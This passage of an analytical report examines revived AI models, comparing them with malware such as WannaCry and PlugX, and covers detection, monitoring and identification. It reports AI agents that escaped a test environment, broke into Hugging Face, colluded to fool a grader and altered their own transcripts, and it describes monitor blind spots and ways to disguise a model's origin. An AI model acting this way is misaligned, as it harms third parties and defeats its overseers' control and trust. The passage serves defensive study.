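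Dark Reading's *Russia-Linked Turla APT Sneakily Co-Opts Ancient Andromeda USB Infections* quotes a Mandiant analyst who had seen groups re-register each other's domains but had never seen one deliver malware to another's victims. Computer Weekly reports that Turla also spread the infected USB drives, but Mandiant thinks a different group was probably responsible for the original infection. If so, Turla revived malware that it had neither written nor installed.

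This is the malware case most similar to a stranger reviving a dormant AI model. The botnet had been inactive for about four years, and anyone could take over some of the remaining infections for the price of a domain name. Nobody could have estimated the revival rate from the malware itself, because it depended on whether somebody noticed that the domain names were for sale.

The revivals were also far from independent. A single registration could reach every computer that was looking for that domain, much like the published guide in the worked example. Cleaning 90% of the computers would have left Turla fewer victims to choose from, but it would hardly have made the registration less likely. Defenders could have prevented all of this by continuing to pay for the domains. Stored AI weights do not contact anyone, so a stranger can't reactivate every dormant copy by buying a domain, and defenders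 can't prevent reactivation by keeping one.

### Infections that other people hold in check

WannaCry is a worm that spread through a flaw in Windows in May 2017, encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom. Before spreading or encrypting anything, each copy tried to contact an unregistered domain, and stopped if it received an answer. According to SecurityWeek, this was probably a way to detect that someone was studying the malware, since researchers run suspicious programs on isolated test systems that answer requests for any domain, even an unregistered one. After a researcher registered the domain, WannaCry stopped on every newly infected computer that could reach it. People call this a kill-switch domain. Registering it did not help anyone whose files WannaCry had already encrypted.

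Unlike an Andromeda infection, which can do little new harm while it gets no reply, WannaCry is held back only while its kill-switch domain responds, so the domain's owners have to keep it online indefinitely. IBTimes UK's *What are the WannaCry hackers doing now?* describes how attackers soon tried to knock the domain offline by flooding it with traffic. Kryptos Logic, the security company looking after the domain, later moved it to Cloudflare for protection.

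Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017) counted about 727,000 internet addresses that were probably victims in roughly the first two weeks. TechSpot's *WannaCry still lies dormant on thousands of computers* reports that the kill-switch domain still received more than 17 million contacts from over 630,000 addresses in one week of late 2018. These figures suggest that the infections had hardly declined in a year and a half, although they count addresses, which many computers can share.

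The kill switch also works only for copies that check it, and altered versions without the check soon appeared. By 2019 the security company Sophos knew of more than 12,000 variants, and that August it blocked 4.3 million attempts to spread them. Almost all the variants were too damaged to encrypt anything, though they could still copy themselves to unpatched computers. They may have lasted because a victim whose files still open has little reason to look for malware.

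WannaCry is still circulating. Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q2 2026. Non-mobile statistics* (2026) found it in 7.14% of the cases in which the company's products protected a user from ransomware, or about 5,100 people in three months. No other named family had a larger share. This shows how long software can circulate after its creators lose interest, but it is a poor measure of the damage WannaCry still does, because many of those copies were probably broken.

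Hackers linked to the Chinese state have used PlugX, a program for controlling other people's computers, for more than 15 years. Around 2020, one such group, Mustang Panda, made a version that copies itself to USB drives. It spread around the world, and the group later abandoned a server that this version was still trying to reach. In *Unplugging PlugX*, the researchers Aimé and Meslay (2024) explain how they took over the server's address in September 2023 by buying it for $7.

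Requests began arriving at about 1,000 a second. The Record's *PlugX malware infections more than 170 countries* reports that the researchers' company, Sekoia, had expected a few thousand victims. Over six months it received requests from 2.5 million IP addresses, with 90,000 to 100,000 connecting on any given day.

PlugX had no reliable way to check who was sending it commands. Part of the encryption key was in the malware, where anyone could find it, and the server supplied the rest. SecurityWeek points out that anybody who controlled the address could therefore have sent commands to all these computers. Aimé and Meslay say that they have used the same $7 method successfully in other cases, so PlugX was probably not an isolated case. They advise defenders to assume that somebody could reuse a dead botnet, especially if it is also a worm.

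### Deleting files on other people's computers

Once Aimé and Meslay had the address, deleting PlugX was technically easy. The malware includes a command to delete itself, and a single reply from the server was enough to trigger it on any infected computer. However, an infected USB drive would keep its copy and could reinfect the computer. The researchers also designed a program that would clean a drive, but only if it was plugged in at the time. The program would have moved folders and removed files on a stranger's drive, which they considered very intrusive.

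Running commands on someone's computer without permission is generally illegal, even if the purpose is to remove malware. According to The Record, Sekoia was worried about this and left the decision on whether to remove the malware to national authorities. A mistake could also have damaged thousands of computers.

It eventually built a website where each participating country could choose which networks to clean. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for data on their infected networks, 22 were interested in cleaning them and 10 went ahead, mostly with the simpler method. They sent 59,475 cleaning commands to 5,539 addresses, or about eleven per address. Some addresses probably had many infected computers behind them, and some computers may have been reinfected from a USB drive.

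In the United States, the FBI tested the deletion command to confirm that it did no other damage and collected no content from the computers. The government then obtained nine warrants, the first in August 2024, eleven months after Sekoia took over the address. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* reports that the operation deleted the malware from about 4,258 computers and networks. The FBI notified the owners through their internet providers. Courthouse News notes that the operation used the malware's own code to delete it.

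The American total and the 5,539 addresses add up to fewer than 10,000, while at least 90,000 addresses had been contacting Sekoia every day. These counts aren't strictly comparable, but the clean-up evidently missed most of the infections. Keeping control of the address protected far more people, at least from anyone who wanted to use that server.

Police who wanted to delete a hidden copy of an AI model would face a similar legal problem and a harder technical one. A warrant from one country would not normally cover a computer in another, and the computer's owner might not know the file was there. Model weights have no built-in command to delete themselves, so the police would need another way into the machine. If the copy were on a rented server, though, the hosting company could delete it.

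### Malware that depends on an AI model

Some recent malware relies on an AI model that runs on someone else's servers. MalTerminal, which researchers at the security company SentinelOne described in 2025, uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to write malicious code while the program is running. This requires an API key, a kind of password that identifies a customer's account. If OpenAI cancels the key or retires the model, existing copies of MalTerminal can no longer get their code. OpenAI can do this in minutes, without a court order or international cooperation.

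An attacker can get around revoked keys by opening another account or switching to a different model, but only copies that still receive updates would then work again. Revoking keys should therefore work best against old, abandoned infections, which an ordinary takedown tends to leave in place.

Malware that carried its own weights would not need an API key, so nobody could disable it by closing an account. It would also keep working after the model's developer withdrew the original. The worm in Anthropic's device experiment was an intermediate case, because it still depended on a central server that defenders could have seized. Criminals do not seem to be relying on self-contained AI malware yet. Recorded Future (2026) found that attackers in the first half of the year mainly used AI to improve existing malware and intrusion methods, and generally did not use it for fully autonomous attacks.

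### Where the comparison with AI models breaks down

Police can seize a server running malware, but if the code is public, they can't take it away from everybody else. The same is true of open-weight models. The source code of Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for testing a company's defences, leaked long ago. In 2025 Cobalt Strike accounted for more than half of the control servers that Recorded Future found for tools of this kind, partly because the leaked code is still available. Five of the ten most common programs for remotely controlling computers were open source.

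The comparison between malware and AI models is weaker on file size. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *Lumma Stealer infection with Sectop RAT (ArechClient2)* describes a 3.9 MB Lumma download, which takes under two seconds at 20 megabits per second. A 15 GB set of model weights, which fits on a consumer graphics card, is nearly 4,000 times as large and would take 100 minutes at the same speed. Defenders therefore have a much better chance of noticing a model being transferred over the network.

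Size is a less reliable sign on disk. The same download unpacked into an 806 MB file because somebody had padded the malware with zeros. A language model with 1.6 billion parameters at 4 bits each would be about the same size. But the zeros compress to almost nothing for the download, while model weights hardly compress at all.

Lumma will also run on almost any Windows computer, whereas a capable AI model needs far more memory than most infected machines have. Probably few of the computers in the PlugX botnet could have run one at a useful speed, so even a very large botnet might give a model few places to run. But a revived model could operate an ordinary botnet from one good server without running on the infected computers, and an AI agent able to register domain names might find an abandoned botnet as Turla did.

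A revived AI model would differ most from malware in how it could adapt to new defences. WannaCry depends on a flaw for which Microsoft issued a fix in 2017, and the worm can't look for another. Eurojust explains that Emotet's code changed each time it ran, which helped it get past antivirus programs that search for known code, but this did not give it new methods of attack. The people running Lumma decided to move it away from Cloudflare and did the work themselves. If police had arrested them all, the copies on victims' computers would have kept contacting dead servers until somebody else took over the addresses. A capable model running as an agent could look for new flaws and rent new servers itself, so arresting the person who revived it might not be enough to stop it.

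## Detecting a revived model

A dormant copy produces no activity, so people can detect it only once it is revived and starts to use computing power, exchange data with other machines and act on them. How long they take to notice it largely determines d, the removal rate in the growth equation, because they can't stop a revived model before they notice it.

The developer usually has the best view of what a model is doing, but only while the model runs on the developer's own servers. In September 2025 Anthropic caught a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to target about thirty organisations. Anthropic linked the group to the Chinese state and found that the agent did 80–90% of the work. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), most of them at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, point out that Anthropic could see the wider campaign because the group ran it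 through one company's service. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no developer would have seen any of the campaign.

An attacker can also divide the work between models. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a test in which Llama 70B and Claude 3 Opus succeeded at writing malicious code 43% of the time when used together, compared with 3% when used separately. Someone with a revived model could use it for the steps that a commercial model would refuse, and send the commercial model only harmless-looking requests.

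### Computing power

A cloud company knows who is paying for its chips, how many each customer rents and for how long. It can also measure how hard the chips are working and how much data goes in and out. Checking customers' identities should stop a known criminal from renting under their own name. It does much less against a front company or a stolen account, and nothing if the model runs on a hijacked server. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* (2026) describes an attacker who took over an exposed AI server, set up an autonomous hacking agent called Strix on it and directed it at other people's systems. An identity check would have led to the server's owner, who knew nothing about the attack.

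A provider can also try to work out what kind of job a customer is running, which is called workload classification. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks and sends large amounts of data between them. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips, and the load rises and falls with the number of requests. A provider can use these patterns to tell a large training run from everyday use without reading the customer's data. But a revived model is already trained, so from the outside it looks much like a customer-service chatbot. Telling the two apart would require inspecting the weights or the text, which contracts and encryption often prevent.

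Monitoring power use has the same limitation. At the earlier figure of 10 kilowatts for a server with eight chips, a cluster of 100,000 chips draws about 125 megawatts, which the electricity company would almost certainly notice. A trillion-parameter model needs one such server, which draws about as much as a home charger for an electric car. A model that fits on one consumer graphics card uses no more electricity than a video game, and no cloud provider oversees its use.

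A running model also needs little bandwidth. At 300 tokens a second and about four characters per token, it outputs 1.2 kilobytes a second, less than a phone call uses. Copying the weights is much easier to notice, but that may have happened years before the revival.

Compute monitoring is therefore better at finding large operations than single instances. In the earlier example of an outbreak that doubles every 25 days, one instance becomes about 150 in six months and 22,000 in a year. If each needs its own eight-chip server, they draw 1.5 megawatts after six months and 220 megawatts after a year. The 1.5 megawatts could go unnoticed if spread over a few dozen data centres, and defenders would already have lost control by the time the power use stood out.

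### Traffic from an agent

Wherever a revived model runs, it has to contact other people's machines to attack them, and the owners of those machines can keep records. Elastic (2026), a company that sells security software, lists signs that responders noticed in the July intrusion at Hugging Face. OpenAI's models carried out about 17,600 actions in roughly five days, or about one every 25 seconds, day and night. They repeated actions that had already succeeded, sometimes seconds apart, and followed skilled moves with malformed or pointless commands. They also took routes that no person would choose and left encryption keys behind.

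Many of these signs come from an agent losing track of its own work, so they should become rarer as agents improve. Elastic recommends using them as supporting evidence and relying mainly on outcomes, such as a program collecting passwords or contacting an unusual address. This is sensible because stolen passwords matter whether a person, a new model or an old one took them. But a company could then detect and end an attack without learning that a revived model was behind it.

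Agent traffic by itself is a weak sign of trouble, because most companies now have to expect visits from agents that are shopping, searching or testing software for somebody. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* reports that AI-driven traffic tripled in a year on the platform of one firm, Human Security. Mittelsteadt and colleagues also expect malicious agents to blend in with the agents that organisations use to run their own computers, and to vary their methods too much for defenders to build a stable profile of them. Some malware is already designed to vary its code. Google found a program called PROMPTFLUX that includes a request to Google's Gemini model to rewrite the program's entire code every hour.

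### Decoys for AI agents

A honeypot is a decoy that looks valuable to an attacker but has no legitimate users, so any visit is suspicious. Palisade Research, which ran the self-replication experiment, also operates a honeypot designed to catch AI agents.

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes decoy servers designed to distinguish between ordinary attack software, AI agents and people. The servers appear to be badly secured, and some had addresses suggesting a government defence project. A visitor who connects sees a message addressed to language models, asking them to enter a particular command. Ordinary attack software can't understand the request, but an AI agent may obey it. A person could obey it too, so the honeypot also measures response time. Reworr and Volkov's test agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, which is less time than people need to read and type.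 In one session, the visitor followed the instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands, so Reworr and Volkov thought it was probably a person playing along.

| Period | Attempts to connect or break in | Potential AI agents | Confirmed by both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three months or so | 8,130,731 | 8 | Not given |
| To December 2025 | 16,629,593 | 14 | 3 |
| To early 2026 | Over 21 million | 14 | 3 |

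The December figures come from the project's dashboard (Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*), and the latest figures come from Mittelsteadt and colleagues. More than four million attempts between the two counts produced no new potential agent. The 14 detections came from only seven internet addresses, three of which accounted for ten detections, so there may have been fewer than 14 attackers.

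These counts are probably too low. The honeypot imitates only one kind of service, remote login, and attracts mostly opportunistic attacks on low-value targets. It also misses any agent that ignores the planted message. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers increasingly train models to resist such messages. A model stored for two years would have missed the latest of that training, so this kind of honeypot might catch it more easily than a new model. On very slow hardware, though, the stored model could look human in the timing test, because a 20-token command takes 51 seconds at the 0.39 tokens a second that Anthropic's researchers got from fifteen TV boxes.

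Agents can also learn to recognise decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite a hacking agent that identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its instructions included clues to look for, and 19% of the time without them. Their own decoys use no planted commands and instead require visitors to write something revealing to get what they came for.

By late summer 2026, the Palisade figures were no longer a good guide to how common attacking agents were. GreyNoise (2026), which runs a large network of decoy sensors, had been tracking attacks from one internet address since early July. On 31 August, it saw an attacker at that address, probably a Russian speaker, use AI to develop, test and carry out attacks on PaperCut, a program for managing office printers. PaperCut had issued emergency fixes four days earlier. SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents* (2026)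 reports that the attacker used hundreds of agents, compromised hundreds of organisations and quickly gained administrator control of the network in at least 12 cases. The sensors let GreyNoise study the attack without waiting for a victim to investigate, but they didn't prevent it.

### Signs of an old model

Decoys and traffic patterns can show that an agent is present, but not that its model came out of storage. A better clue is the model's ignorance of events after its knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends. A model revived after three years might get the year wrong, try to use a web service that has since closed, or install a version of a program that people no longer use. The owner of the system it is using could see these mistakes in the logs.

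Researchers can estimate a model's training cutoff from its outputs. In *Dated Data*, a 2024 study, Cheng and colleagues measured which of several successive versions of the same documents a model predicted best. The estimates often differed from the cutoffs developers had announced, partly because new collections of web pages contain a lot of old text. This method requires the probabilities the model assigns to each word, which someone under attack can't obtain.

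A defender has to rely on what the agent happens to mention, so they can rule out an old model more confidently than they can identify one. If the agent refers to a program released in March 2026 without having looked it up, its training ended after that. But an agent that mentions nothing later than 2024 may still be a newer model that had no reason to mention anything more recent.

Whoever revives a model can easily hide much of the evidence that its knowledge is out of date. Putting today's date in the prompt corrects the most obvious mistake. A search tool lets the model look up which services and versions are current. Even without one, an agent that calls a service that has shut down will get an error message and probably try something else, so the log may contain only one odd request. This evidence should be most useful when someone restarts a model by accident or runs it in a very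 basic scaffold.

New models also make mistakes of this kind, because developers release them months after their training data ends, and most of that data is older still. Old scripts that nobody has updated make them too. Correctly guessing that a model is old doesn't show that anything is wrong, since many people legitimately run old open-weight models. Finding a model that its developer had retired and never published would be much stronger evidence of a problem.

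### One case in a million

When revived models are rare, even a good test for them produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a company monitors a million agent sessions, one of which belongs to a revived model. Its test always catches the real case and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. The company gets about a thousand false alarms and one real one, so any given alarm has about a 0.1% chance of being real. If each alarm takes fifteen minutes to check, checking them all would take one analyst about 250 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work.

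| Sessions for each true case | False-alarm rate | False alarms for each true case |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

Monitoring a hundredth as many sessions helps as much as making the test a hundred times more accurate, provided the real case is still among them. Honeypots narrow the search in this way because hardly anyone has an honest reason to visit one. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose giving hard-to-forge identifiers to agents that deal with power grids and other critical infrastructure, so that defenders could concentrate on agents without one. A revived model using a stolen identifier would get past this filter, but the identifier would leave a record to follow.

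Requiring a second clue reduces false alarms but can also rule out the real case. Suppose half of revived models make a mistake typical of older models, compared with 5% of other agents. If the company checks only the alarms where the agent also made such a mistake, the thousand false alarms fall to fifty, but there is a 50% chance of discarding the true one. If a search tool reduces the share of revived models that make the mistake to 10%, the company still has fifty false alarms and a 90% chance of missing the real case. These figures assume that the two signs are independent, which they probably aren't, because a badly built but harmless agent may well both behave erratically and use outdated software.

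AI can do some of the checking. In one exercise that Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe, a partly autonomous system halved the number of alerts that people had to review and cut the average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes. Even with that reduction, a thousand false alarms would leave people with 500 to review.

Defenders have a better chance of detecting the agent if it has to do many things. Suppose an intrusion takes 20 steps and defenders have an independent 5% chance of noticing each. They would miss the whole intrusion 36% of the time, but only 12% of the time if they raised the chance per step to 10%. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a similar result from Lohn's modelling, that modest improvements in detection can sharply reduce an attacker's chance of success. The same logic supports Redwood Research's hope of catching an AI during the long series of actions that a catastrophe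 would require, but it does not help against a revived instance that does very little.

### Seven months to find an intrusion

Anthropic had an unusually good opportunity to detect its own models' intrusions, but it still missed one for months. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on 30 July 2026, after searching about 141,000 test runs. In September, Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

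The July search missed this incident because Anthropic used an AI agent to find the tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and the agent overlooked a set of them. Staff found those tests in August while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and is investigating the incidents independently. Nobody had checked those transcripts for misconduct, so a better method of detecting it would not have helped.

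Anthropic then searched far more widely, scanning roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and having Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Those incidents comprised seven test runs, so the scan flagged about 1.3 million transcripts for each of these runs. Many of the flagged transcripts presumably did show internet access, as the scan intended, but few involved a serious incident. A person spending one minute on each would have needed about 77 years of full-time work, so the search was practical only because an AI could do the reading.

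This was an easy case in several ways. The models ran with Anthropic's permission, in tests that an outside partner had mistakenly left connected to the internet. Anthropic kept a transcript of everything they did, including their written reasoning, which a developer would not have for a stolen copy. It found no attempt to conceal evidence. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database.

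These runs ended by themselves, so the delay didn't give the models longer to act. If it took seven months to find an instance that kept running, d would be about 1.7 a year. That is lower than the b of 2 in the first worked example, so the number of instances would grow.

Anthropic also checked whether its current safeguards would have caught the three earlier incidents. Its new monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. A second kind, which reviews the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to classify its actions as causing no real harm. Monitors that judge actions seem safer than monitors that rely on a model's explanation of them, but neither kind works on a server where it hasn't been installed.

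### Rogue deployments inside AI companies

An unauthorised instance that an AI starts inside the company that made it should be the easiest kind to detect. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines this case at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to information about how they monitored them. METR concluded that AI agents at these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but that they did not have the means to make those deployments withstand serious security and monitoring.

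A model could have reasons other than escape to start extra instances. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) explains that companies train models to finish difficult tasks within a limited allowance of computing power, and extra instances would give a model more of it. Agents often inherit the permissions of the employee they work for, which can include starting jobs on the company's cloud.

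For the report, David Rein of METR spent three weeks at Anthropic imagining how a malicious Claude might set up a hidden deployment. Rein found gaps that could have let one start unnoticed, with enough computing power for about one copy of a frontier model. If the deployment tried to accomplish anything significant, Rein expected Anthropic to discover it within a few days, or at most weeks. If discovery took three days or three weeks, for example, d would be about 120 or 17 a year, at least ten times the rate implied by the seven-month delay.

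The company has many chances to notice a revived model, because it holds the cloud logs, bills, network records and agents' transcripts. A rogue agent would have to keep all of these consistent during an investigation, and the agents METR studied were poor at this kind of work. They gave incoherent justifications and checked on their own sabotage in ways that drew attention. Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance when METR asked them to distinguish 16 effective strategies for evading monitoring from 16 ineffective ones. Anthropic and OpenAI also required two people to approve access to the weights, so an agent trying to start a stored model would normally have to involve somebody else.

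METR's findings are valuable because outsiders rarely see this information, but the companies took part voluntarily. Any of them could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the release of its information, and METR says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor important to its conclusions. The assessment's age is a larger problem. It is now nine months old, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. It planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. In the July intrusion, OpenAI's models kept moving the channel they used to control their attack from one public service to another. Their weights never left OpenAI, so this was not a rogue deployment that outlasted an investigation, but such a deployment would need the same skill.

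## Identifying the model and whoever runs it

Detecting a hostile AI agent may not reveal which model it is running, which copy of the weights it came from, or who is responsible for it. These questions need different evidence. Even if investigators prove that an agent runs a popular open-weight model, a very large number of people could have started it. Police could also arrest whoever rented the server without learning which model was on it.

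### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face had a record of thousands of actions from the July 2026 intrusion into its systems but did not know which model had taken them.

OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in attacking software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the limits of what the models could do, and it intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents contacted one another through an internal server that supplied software packages. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. In under a week they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to fool the program that graded their work.

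From 8 July, some agents used a flaw in that server to reach the internet, according to OpenAI's technical report. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about the test. On 10 July one agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them with the others. Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents were trying to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who studied the agents' written reasoning, think the agents were mainly trying to find out how the marking worked.

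Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack that AI agents had run from start to finish. The company had used GLM-5.2 to reconstruct the timeline from its log and list the credentials the attacker had touched. It also thought it recognised the scaffold as a type built for security research. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's later technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. But on 16 July Hugging Face couldn't tell which model was inside the scaffold, or whether the attacker was misusing a company's service or running an open-weight model. It reported the intrusion to the police anyway. Early the next week, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* noted that the company still had not publicly named an attacker or a kind of model.

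OpenAI didn't know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later a security monitor flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym test.

OpenAI and Hugging Face linked the agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face on 20 July by comparing records. OpenAI's investigators had found an outside storage account where the agents kept files, including some Hugging Face credentials. When they warned Hugging Face, it replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials while cleaning up after the intrusion. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

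Hugging Face's evidence led to an account and a server name, but only OpenAI's logs showed which model each agent had been running. If a thief had run the same research model on a rented machine, Hugging Face would have had the same record of the attack, but no developer would have had the matching logs or received an alert.

### Records that agents have altered

OpenAI's own records also needed checking. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. At least 20% of the agents had shown clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained successful alterations, so the record of an action didn't match what the computer had done. In every case Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents wanted to deceive the marking program, not human investigators. The researchers found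 only small, obvious trial alterations, but they could have missed subtler ones.

To check that the transcripts were nearly complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran the research model and 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol, though a few may have run something else. There was too much text for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of it. They acknowledge that they can't rule out that it misled them about its own part in the attack.

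Notes and credentials left by one agent can also confuse an investigation when another agent picks them up. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents running a different research model found keys and code the earlier agents had left, and used them to regain administrator access to the package server. An investigator who assumed that one set of keys meant one attacker would have mistaken two models for one. Reused credentials are good evidence that two incidents are connected, but not that the same model was behind both. Similarly, the use of a dormant model's old credentials doesn't prove that the model has been revived, because anyone who finds them can use them.

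### Asking the model questions

Without the developer's logs, an investigator has to work from the model's behaviour. This is easiest if the model will answer questions, for example because somebody is offering it as a chatbot.

Asking a model for its name is an unreliable way to identify it. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) reports that few models correctly named their developer and only one gave its exact version. Several gave their name as ChatGPT, usually because their developers had trained them on text from OpenAI's models. An operator can also instruct a model to give a false name.

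LLMmap, an identification tool by Pasquini and colleagues, sends a model eight questions chosen because different models answer them differently. Some ask about the model's creator or training, where even wrong answers are distinctive. Others make a harmful request, because models refuse in different ways, or mix several languages in one sentence. A small neural network then compares the answers with those of 42 known models. It picked the right model 95.3% of the time with eight questions and about 90% with three. The researchers had varied the models' instructions and settings, so the tool wasn't just recognising fixed replies.

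Pasquini and colleagues' method for identifying models did worst on Meta's Llama 3 70B, with about 85% accuracy, mostly because it confused the model with close relatives, such as a version that another company had trained further. An operator can also interfere with the answers. When the researchers replaced refusals and self-descriptions with other text, accuracy fell by more than half. Switching to other kinds of questions brought accuracy back to near its earlier level, and even everyday requests worked if there were enough of them. To hide the model completely, an operator would have to distort so many answers that the model became much less useful.

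In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used LLMmap to test "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to resell access to well-known models. Of the 24 model offerings they tested, 11 failed the identity check and another three gave answers unusually far from the official model's. On a medical exam, what the resellers sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 37%, compared with 84% for the real one. Zhang and colleagues treat a match with another model as evidence of substitution, not proof. They also note that a service that passes today could change models tomorrow. Somebody could similarly sell access to a revived model under a false name.

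A hacking agent is harder to identify because it has no reason to answer its victim's questions. A defender might be able to ask a few through a decoy server that gets agents to respond.

### Comparing answers with a known copy

An investigator who suspects a particular model can compare the unidentified system's answers with those of a known copy of that model. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as the standard statistical problem of deciding whether two samples could have come from the same source. The investigator sends the same prompts to both many times and checks whether the answers differ by more than chance would explain.

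Suppose the known copy begins its answer to a prompt with "Certainly" 30% of the time, and the suspect copy does so 50% of the time. With ten answers from each, this gap is less than one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. With 200 answers from each, it is more than four standard errors, and chance is a very poor explanation. A real test would compare whole answers to many prompts, which reveals smaller differences.

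The test checks whether two models give the same distribution of answers, which is a stricter condition than whether one came from the other. Rounding the weights, adding a hidden instruction or training the model a little further can each change that distribution. A failed test therefore doesn't clear a suspect who may have modified the model.

Relaxing the test to accept similar answers can produce false matches. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that two models trained separately on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its own modified version. Similar answers alone are therefore weak evidence of where a model came from.

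### Comparing weights

If police seize the machine, they can examine the weights directly. An exact copy has the same hash as the original, so computing the hash is enough to identify it, but identifying a modified copy requires a statistical test.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) presents a way to test whether two models were trained independently. Training starts from random numbers, and many of a network's internal units are interchangeable at the start, so two models with separate random starts have no reason to arrange their units in the same order. The test creates alternative versions of one model that would have been equally likely, for instance by reordering its units, and checks whether the real pair is more alike than pairs made with these versions. Among the 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models, it correctly identified every related pair. It also worked when one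 of the models had gone through long further training.

This test fails if someone changes the model's architecture or deliberately disguises the weights. An alternative version can still tell related models from unrelated ones in practice and show which parts two models share, but it can't give an exact probability of error.

Ordinary modifications barely hide a model's origin. *AttnDiff* (2026) reports how similar the weights of Meta's Llama 2 7B are to those of six models made from it, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

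| Model made from Llama 2 7B | Further training, in tokens | Similarity of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Finance | 5 million | 0.9979 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 370 million | 0.9985 |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 0.9965 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2 | 13 billion | 0.9390 |
| CodeLLaMA | 500 billion | 0.5301 |
| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.5052 |

The match becomes much weaker only after further training on about 500 billion tokens, a quarter of what Meta used to train Llama 2. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter per token, so retraining a model of this size would take about 15,000 hours on one H100 chip at 40% of its top speed. At the rental prices given earlier, that is $36,000–58,000. A determined thief could afford this for a small model, though disguising the weights without retraining would be cheaper. The cost of retraining grows with the number of parameters in use, and the thief would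 also need suitable text and would risk damaging the abilities that made the model worth stealing.

### Traces of the training order

Kuditipudi and colleagues found a way to test where a model came from without access to its weights. A language model retains text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. Developers usually shuffle their training data, so its order is random and effectively unique, and that order leaves a faint trace in the finished model. A model that someone else trained should not show the same trace.

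The developer takes a large sample of its training texts, measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each one, and calculates the correlation between that probability and the text's position in the training order. For an unrelated model, the correlation should be close to zero. For a related model it is still tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but even a tiny correlation is convincing with enough texts, because the strength of the evidence, in standard errors, is roughly the correlation times the square root of the number of texts. A correlation of 0.01 gives one standard error with 10,000 texts, which could easily be chance, and ten with a million texts, which would essentially never happen by chance.

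Kuditipudi and colleagues tested about 40 models that other people had made by further training Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models whose training order is public. For all but six, the probability of so strong a correlation arising by chance was at most about one in 100 million. Three of the weakest results came from small models whose further training had hidden their origin only by making them much worse at predicting text. The method also suggested that a Pythia model researchers often use was trained on a different version of the data than its documentation stated.

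The test can take millions of tokens of queries. It also needs the probabilities the model assigns to text, though an investigator can estimate these roughly from its ordinary answers.

Identifying a model from text alone is much harder. One approach is to find phrases in the suspect text that also appear in the training data, and check whether they come disproportionately from late in training. With 1.28 million tokens from an unmodified model, the typical result had a 2.5% probability of arising by chance, and lowering that to 0.2% took 6.4 million tokens. If each of the 17,000 actions in Hugging Face's log contained 20 tokens, the whole log would contain only 340,000. Commands are also more repetitive than ordinary prose, which probably weakens the test further.

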